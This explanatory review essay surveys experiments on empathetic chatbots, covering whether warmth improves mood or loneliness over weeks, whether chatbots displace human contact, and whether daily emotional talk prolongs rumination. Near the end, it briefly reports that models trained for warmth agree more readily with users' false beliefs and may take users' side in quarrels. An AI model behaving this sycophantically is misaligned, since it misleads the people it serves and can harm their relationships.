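In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let people choose between replies truthfully labelled as human or AI. In the first three of their four studies, people imagined themselves in situations written by researchers or taken from earlier work, then picked a reply from a "human" or an "AI" deck. They picked the human deck 57% to 62% of the time, yet they rated the AI's replies as more empathetic and said they felt more heard with them. The gap in ratings was over 0.8 points on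 a seven-point scale when research assistants had written the human replies, but only about 0.2 when earlier research had selected the human replies for their quality.

In the fourth study, 148 people each described six situations from their own lives and chose whether a human or an AI should respond. They then received replies to up to two of the situations from the kind of responder they had chosen. Although people chose a human 58% of the time, they again rated the AI's replies higher, by 0.26 points. But they had decided which situations to take to the AI, and they may have kept the hardest ones for a human. The AI's replies also did not reliably beat good human replies on how authentic the replies felt or how connected people felt to the responder.

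### Chatbots that claim to have feelings

In Study 3, with 401 people, Folk and colleagues found that a chatbot's benefits relative to a human partner may shrink when it claims too much humanity. When users know they are talking to a machine, a line such as "Ouch, that makes me sad too" could draw attention to the shared feeling it is least able to offer. The larger label penalty for shared feeling in Rubin's experiments is consistent with this, as is Seitz's finding that "feeling with" lines made a chatbot seem less authentic.

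However, *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* cites an experiment in which people discussed something stressful with a chatbot. Their stress fell most when the chatbot both validated their feelings and disclosed something about itself. In a three-week study, a chatbot's disclosures led people to disclose more and to feel more intimacy with it.

These findings are compatible if the content of the disclosure matters. A chatbot can reveal something about itself that could be true of a machine, or it can claim a childhood and a broken heart. Kleinert's invented students made human claims of this second kind, and they had an advantage over real students only among people who believed the invented students were real. A companion chatbot can't rely on that belief unless its maker deceives users, and the deception would stop working once they found out.

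The safest empathetic reply to the person with few likes may be one that is true whoever says it, such as "Anyone would be put out by that." It shows understanding without making a claim about the speaker. But in Liu and Sundar's experiment, cognitive empathy worked less well than sympathy, even from a chatbot. An experiment could settle the matter by giving excluded people who know they are talking to a machine one of three replies: this one, "I'm sorry that happened", or "That makes me sad too". Researchers would then ask about their mood and how genuine the reply seemed.

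## Following users for weeks

The person whose introduction got few likes might return to the chatbot every evening for a month. A sentence that comforted them on the first night may feel formulaic by the twentieth. The chats may also replace a second try at the group or a phone call to a friend. An experiment that ends ten minutes after one conversation can't detect either effect.

In *Social snacking with a virtual agent*, Krämer, Lucas and colleagues (2018) had 79 people interact for a single session with an animated character whose nonverbal behaviour either responded to theirs or did not. Responsiveness made no overall difference to how connected people felt to the character. But people with a strong need to belong were less willing to take part in social activities after meeting the responsive version, so a responsive agent may reduce the desire for company among the people who need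 it most.

That result comes from part of a small sample, so it could easily be due to chance. It also concerns what people said they were willing to do, and it takes longer to find out whether they then stay at home.

### Trials that change the chatbot's manner

*Establishing and maintaining long-term human-computer relationships* (Bickmore and Picard, 2005) reports an early month-long trial in which 101 people were given an exercise programme meant for daily use. Some had an animated coach with social skills such as small talk and empathy, while others had a coach that did the same job without them. After four weeks, the first group still liked, respected and trusted their coach more than the second group did, and were keener to carry on with it.

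The appeal of a warm manner can therefore outlast the first few days. The trial tests empathy only as one ingredient, because the small talk might have won people over without it. The result also concerns what people thought of the coach, which is closer to companionship than to mood. (The WhatsApp coaching trial described earlier lasted longer, at six weeks, but ended with 13 people who had barely noticed the empathy.)

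*Towards Understanding Emotional Intelligence for Behavior Change Chatbots* (Ghandeharioun, McDuff and colleagues, 2019) came closer to a clean test of empathy and measured mood. Five times a day for a week, a phone app asked 39 people how they felt. They answered by dragging a marker around a grid with pleasantness on one axis and energy on the other. The neutral version of the app replied with something like "Thanks for the rating." The empathetic version chose its reply according to the quarter of the grid the marker was in, for example "Oh I see. I'm sorry to hear that" for a bad mood. It also used emojis, averaging one for every six or seven words. The two versions were otherwise alike.

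People using the empathetic app gave positive reports 80.6% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the neutral one. The published p-value is 0.009, but it doesn't match the spreads printed beside the averages. The closest match comes from reading those spreads as standard errors, which gives a p-value just under 0.05. A questionnaire about the whole week, which people filled in before and after, showed no significant benefit.

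The daily result could reflect a change in which moods people reported, not in how they felt. One participant found the sympathetic replies to a bad mood disheartening, "making me reluctant to mark my mood as such". Someone who is in a good mood 69% of the time would have about 24 good moments and 11 bad ones at the week's 35 prompts. If they ignored the phone at five of the bad ones, 80% of their reports would be positive (24 out of 30) without any change in their mood. Ghandeharioun and colleagues raise this possibility. They also suggest that a week was too short for an effect on the questionnaire, or that their participants were already too happy to improve much.

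When the chatbot both asks about mood and reacts to the answer, its reactions can affect the moods people report. A separate survey avoids that problem, but it doesn't address users' main complaint, that the replies were too strong for mild feelings. One person thought it weird to get "Bummer" after reporting a nearly neutral mood. The app also had only six phrasings for each kind of reply, so people could soon predict them.

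In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study with a modern chatbot. They randomly assigned 981 people to use it for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot, roughly 300 each. None of the assignments significantly affected loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

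This trial tests a livelier manner rather than empathy, since a voice can be engaging without its replies being empathetic. As a test of manner, it was reasonably sensitive. With about 327 people for each kind of voice or text, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d ≈ 0.22 in any one comparison. 404 Media quotes a passage from the March 2025 paper in which some chatbot use "initially appeared beneficial in mitigating loneliness", but the later abstract reports no significant effects of the conditions.

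Fang and colleagues also found that people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had. The researchers did not randomize how much people used it, so lonelier people may simply have talked to it more.

### A month with a warmer or colder model

Kirk and colleagues ran the largest trial that varied a chatbot's manner for weeks. Their 2,028 participants talked to a Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday, and 89% of them completed the month. The researchers added a multiple of their steering vector v, which corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, to the model's internal activity h:

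h′ = h + λv

The five versions ranged from λ = −1, which was cold and formal, to λ = +1, which showed the most bonding behaviour. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. In a separate check with 297 people, bonding behaviour increased steadily with λ and the replies stayed coherent.

Besides empathy, the vector adds humour, talk about the chatbot's own life and claims of human experience, so the trial doesn't test emotional warmth alone. The main comparison is between the warm versions (λ above 0) and the cold ones (λ below 0), which makes warmth look better than a comparison with a neutral chatbot would. The table gives the results on scales from 0 to 100.

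| Measure | Warm minus cold, over the month | Change during the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Gap shrank from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | No clear change |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 | Fell with the warm versions |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell with every version, faster with the warm ones |
| Sadness when the conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose with every version, faster with the warm ones |
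| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Asked only before and after |

The first row shows the novelty wearing off. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, narrowing the gap by about 7 points over the month. An experiment with only one conversation would have found an advantage nearly three times as large as the one that remained at the end.

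The gain in mood was small to begin with. Mood after each conversation, relative to its starting level, fell over the month by 0.12 points per session with the warm versions and 0.04 with the cold ones. If both figures are right, the warm versions' advantage shrank from about 3.3 points to about 1.8. But the decline with the cold versions was not significant on its own, and the two declines may not differ, so it is less certain that the advantage shrank for mood than for engagement.

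Engagement and attachment peaked at a warmth of λ = 0.5, and people liked the λ = 1 version less. Kirk and colleagues also placed 100 existing models on the same scale, and the median model released in 2025 scored 0.28. An ordinary chatbot from that year was therefore closer to the most appealing level of warmth than to the unsteered model, so it makes a poor neutral control.

None of this changed people's wellbeing. The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing into a score for emotional health, and questionnaires on loneliness and social ties into one for social health. The difference between the warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). Even at the upper ends of these intervals, a person with a warm version would be better off than a person with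 a cold one in only 51 to 53 of 100 random pairs.

The researchers were more worried by the combination in the table's lower rows. Over the month, people enjoyed the warm chatbot less and felt less understood by it, yet were sadder when the conversations ended. The researchers distinguish liking an experience from wanting to repeat it. The two usually go together, but in addiction people can want something without liking it. About 23% of participants wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person develops this pattern, an increase of about 4 percentage points (p = 0.025, one-sided). Sadness rose mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so part of the rise may be an ordinary dislike of endings.

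### Trials that compare a chatbot with something else

Three more randomized trials each compared one chatbot with a different activity: the student trial that UBC describes; *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*; and a French trial by Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* None included a neutral chatbot, so they test the effect of using a chatbot, not of its empathy.

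| Trial | People | Days | Chatbot | Comparison | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBC | 296 | 14 | Sam, a supportive friend | Texting a fellow student, or a one-sentence journal | Fell reliably only with the fellow student |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study* | 183 | 21 | Replika, 10 minutes a day | Word games, 10 minutes a day | No significant difference |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 | 28 | Any AI tool, one personal conversation a day | Life as usual | Rose with the chatbot |

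Researchers in the student trial analysed the messages and found that the chatbot, Sam, expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Students exchanged about as many messages with either, eight to ten a day. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that both kinds of chat eased negative mood, but only texting a fellow student clearly reduced loneliness. If expressed empathy were what relieves loneliness, texting Sam should have reduced it more.

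The human partners had advantages that wording alone couldn't give Sam. They had met the student briefly in the laboratory and were going through the same first term. Petrova reports that a third of the people in that group swapped contact details at the end. The comparison shows that many kind replies aren't enough, but it doesn't rule out that the kindness helped, since a neutral Sam might have done even worse.

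Most of the students were not very lonely at the start, which left them less room to improve, though those with human partners did improve. With about 100 people in each group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between Sam and the journal only if it was fairly large (d ≈ 0.4).

The Replika trial was no more sensitive. Its 183 participants, mostly in their twenties to forties, took four surveys during the trial. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or on a broader measure of social health, with questions on belonging and time spent with others.

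Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano, who ran it, did find that people who saw Replika as more human also reported a bigger impact on their relationships with family and friends. The score behind this finding needs careful reading. People rated the impact from harmful to helpful on a seven-point scale, and the researchers took the distance from the midpoint:

impact = |rating − 4|

Someone who thought Replika had badly damaged their friendships (a rating of 1) and someone who thought it had greatly helped them (a rating of 7) both get 3, because both ratings are three points from the midpoint. The link is therefore between seeing the chatbot as human and thinking it has had an impact, good or bad. The impact is also self-reported, and people who are keen on Replika could easily rate both its humanness and its impact highly.

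The French trial was larger than the others. Half of its participants were instructed to talk to a generative AI tool about their experiences, feelings, goals or concerns at least once a day. After 28 days, they were lonelier and less satisfied with their lives than the control group, who had carried on as usual. They also reported more depressive feelings and ate more dinners alone. But they rated their AI conversations as more pleasant than the control group did, according to Osmonbekov's *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (2026).

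These harms may be small. In their *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026), Fréget and colleagues calculated that with 8,000 people they would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, which is too small to notice in an individual. A harm of that size would not show up in the two smaller trials, so the three results don't contradict each other.

The French trial also provides very little evidence on whether empathetic chatbots work better than neutral ones, because people chose their own tool and the researchers never saw the conversations. Some chatbots may have responded with sympathy and others with a list of tips. The control group had no daily task, so the harm could have come from dwelling on personal matters for a month rather than from AI. Adding a third group that wrote about the same topics in a notebook would have distinguished between these explanations.

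### How good moments can fail to add up

Several trials found that people felt better right after a conversation but no better after some weeks. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* likewise found, in its week-long study, that loneliness dropped right after each use. People could feel better after each chat without improving over weeks if the effect fades before the next one.

Suppose every evening's chat lifts mood by b points, and a share r of any lift survives until the next evening. Just before a new chat, what remains of all the earlier ones is

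br + br² + br³ + … = br / (1 − r)

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm versions had an average advantage of 2.5 points, so b = 2.5. If half of each lift lasts through the day, people stay 2.5 points better off, even before they open the app. If a tenth lasts, they are 0.3 points better off on a 100-point scale, and a questionnaire about the past few weeks won't detect it. The trials so far look more like the second case, though none measured how quickly the lift fades. Asking about mood at random times of day, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues did, would measure this.

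A pleasant chat may also leave people's answers to a loneliness questionnaire unchanged. The French trial used a short questionnaire on how often people lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated from others. Someone whose introduction got few likes can have a pleasant chat every night and still truthfully answer "often" to all three.

A chatbot can make people lonelier even when every conversation helps. In an invented example, a chat lowers loneliness by 7 points for an hour, and dinner with a friend lowers it by 7 points for four hours. Each chat is then worth 7 point-hours and each dinner 28. If more than one chat in four replaces a dinner, the person ends up lonelier overall, but will still sincerely tell a researcher that the chats make them feel better. Researchers running these trials have offered three explanations for why the short-term benefits don't accumulate, and one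 is this kind of replacement.

### Nobody to look after

Ruo-Ning Li, who led the student trial, thinks people need to give support as well as get it. Helping a fellow student who is also struggling with the first term makes you feel that you matter. Sam never needed anything, and in the message logs, students expressed far less empathy towards Sam than other students did towards their human partners.

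This fits the explanation, but it would also be true if reciprocity were irrelevant, because people naturally offer less sympathy to a program that has no troubles. A human partner also differs from Sam in other ways that could matter more, such as being able to come along to a party, which Petrova mentions too. The trial didn't vary how much support students could give, so it can't separate the pleasure of helping someone from the prospect of a new friend.

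An experiment could separate the effects of giving and receiving support by pairing students with strangers at a distant university whom they will never meet. In some pairs, both people would support each other. In others, only one person would be allowed to talk about their problems. If Li is right, the person who only receives support should stay about as lonely as Sam's users did. The person who only gives it might do better than either the researchers or the students would expect.

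### Taking the place of people

The evidence that chatbots displace human contact is stronger, because two randomized trials measured contact directly. In the French trial, people who talked to an AI ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov reports that they also spent less time in person with friends and family.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, took the AI away instead. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and blocked their access to more than thirty AI assistants, for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group (p = 0.028). That group also saw more people in person, by 0.18 standard deviations, and did not work any less. The gap between the groups in daily social contact widened over the two weeks.

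Participants rarely used ChatGPT for companionship. About 84% used it mostly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. In written comments, about 8% of the two-week group described asking friends, family or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to an AI. A chatbot can thus replace small moments of human contact, such as asking a colleague how to fix a spreadsheet, without expressing any sympathy. The trial is good evidence that chatbots displace human contact, but it provides no evidence about the effects of empathy.

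The effects were also small, and 42% of the comments reported little or no change in social life. People in the two-week group knew they were giving something up and may have tried to fill the gap. Two weeks after the blocks ended, they were still less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.16 standard deviations. But only 66% of the one-day group answered that survey, compared with 76% of the two-week group, so the comparison is no longer fully random.

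Empathy could make the displacement of human contact worse if people use a kind chatbot more, or if it satisfies some of their wish for company, as Krämer and colleagues suspected. The warm versions in the trial by Kirk and colleagues made people more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. But people who had used them for a month scored no worse on social health than people who had used the cold ones, and the engaging voice in the trial by Fang and colleagues did not significantly reduce contact with other people. On present evidence, time spent with a chatbot reduces human contact somewhat, but a warmer manner doesn't visibly reduce it further within a month.

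PsyPost reports that Folk and Dunn (2026) also suspect that chatbots crowd out human contact. Their year-long survey linked heavier chatbot use with more loneliness later, but this is only a correlation.

### Going over the same problem

Talking about a worry every day might also prolong it. In their plan, written before they had any results, Fréget and colleagues made two opposite predictions. Daily conversations might help people put their concerns in order, or might lead them to ruminate, which means going over a problem repeatedly without getting closer to solving it. After the results came in, Louis Fréget told Osmonbekov that some conversations may have reinforced grievances or prolonged rumination, leaving people a little less inclined to go out or call somebody.

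Empathetic replies could plausibly contribute to this. "You must feel left out. What happened?" shows good cognitive empathy, but on the tenth evening it also invites the user to describe the same snub again. The plan also includes the concern that when people describe a quarrel, the AI may take their side and make it harder to reconcile. Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that models trained for warmth agree more readily with users' false beliefs gives this concern some support.

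Some participants in the study by Ghandeharioun and colleagues described something like rumination after only a week. One found that reporting a stressful moment at work made the feeling more intense. Another noticed how seldom they had picked a happy mood, "which made me a little sad". But they were commenting on being asked about their feelings five times a day, and a neutral chatbot that asked as often would do the same harm.

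Randomly assigning conversation topics gives a better test, and the results mostly don't support the idea that emotional or personal conversations help. Fang and colleagues found no significant difference between people assigned personal conversations and people assigned other kinds. Kirk and colleagues assigned half their participants to discuss emotional and personal matters and half to debate British policy. After a month, those who discussed emotional and personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than the policy debaters, by 0.06 standard deviations (p = 0.033).

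Talking about their troubles for a month does not seem to have harmed people. The emotional talkers ended the month no worse off than 1,506 people in a parallel study who talked to the chatbot only once (a difference of 0.01 standard deviations), while the policy debaters ended it slightly better off. The gap between the two topics therefore seems to reflect a small benefit from arguing about politics rather than harm from rumination. This comparison is weaker than the one between topics because participants were not randomly assigned to one study or the other.
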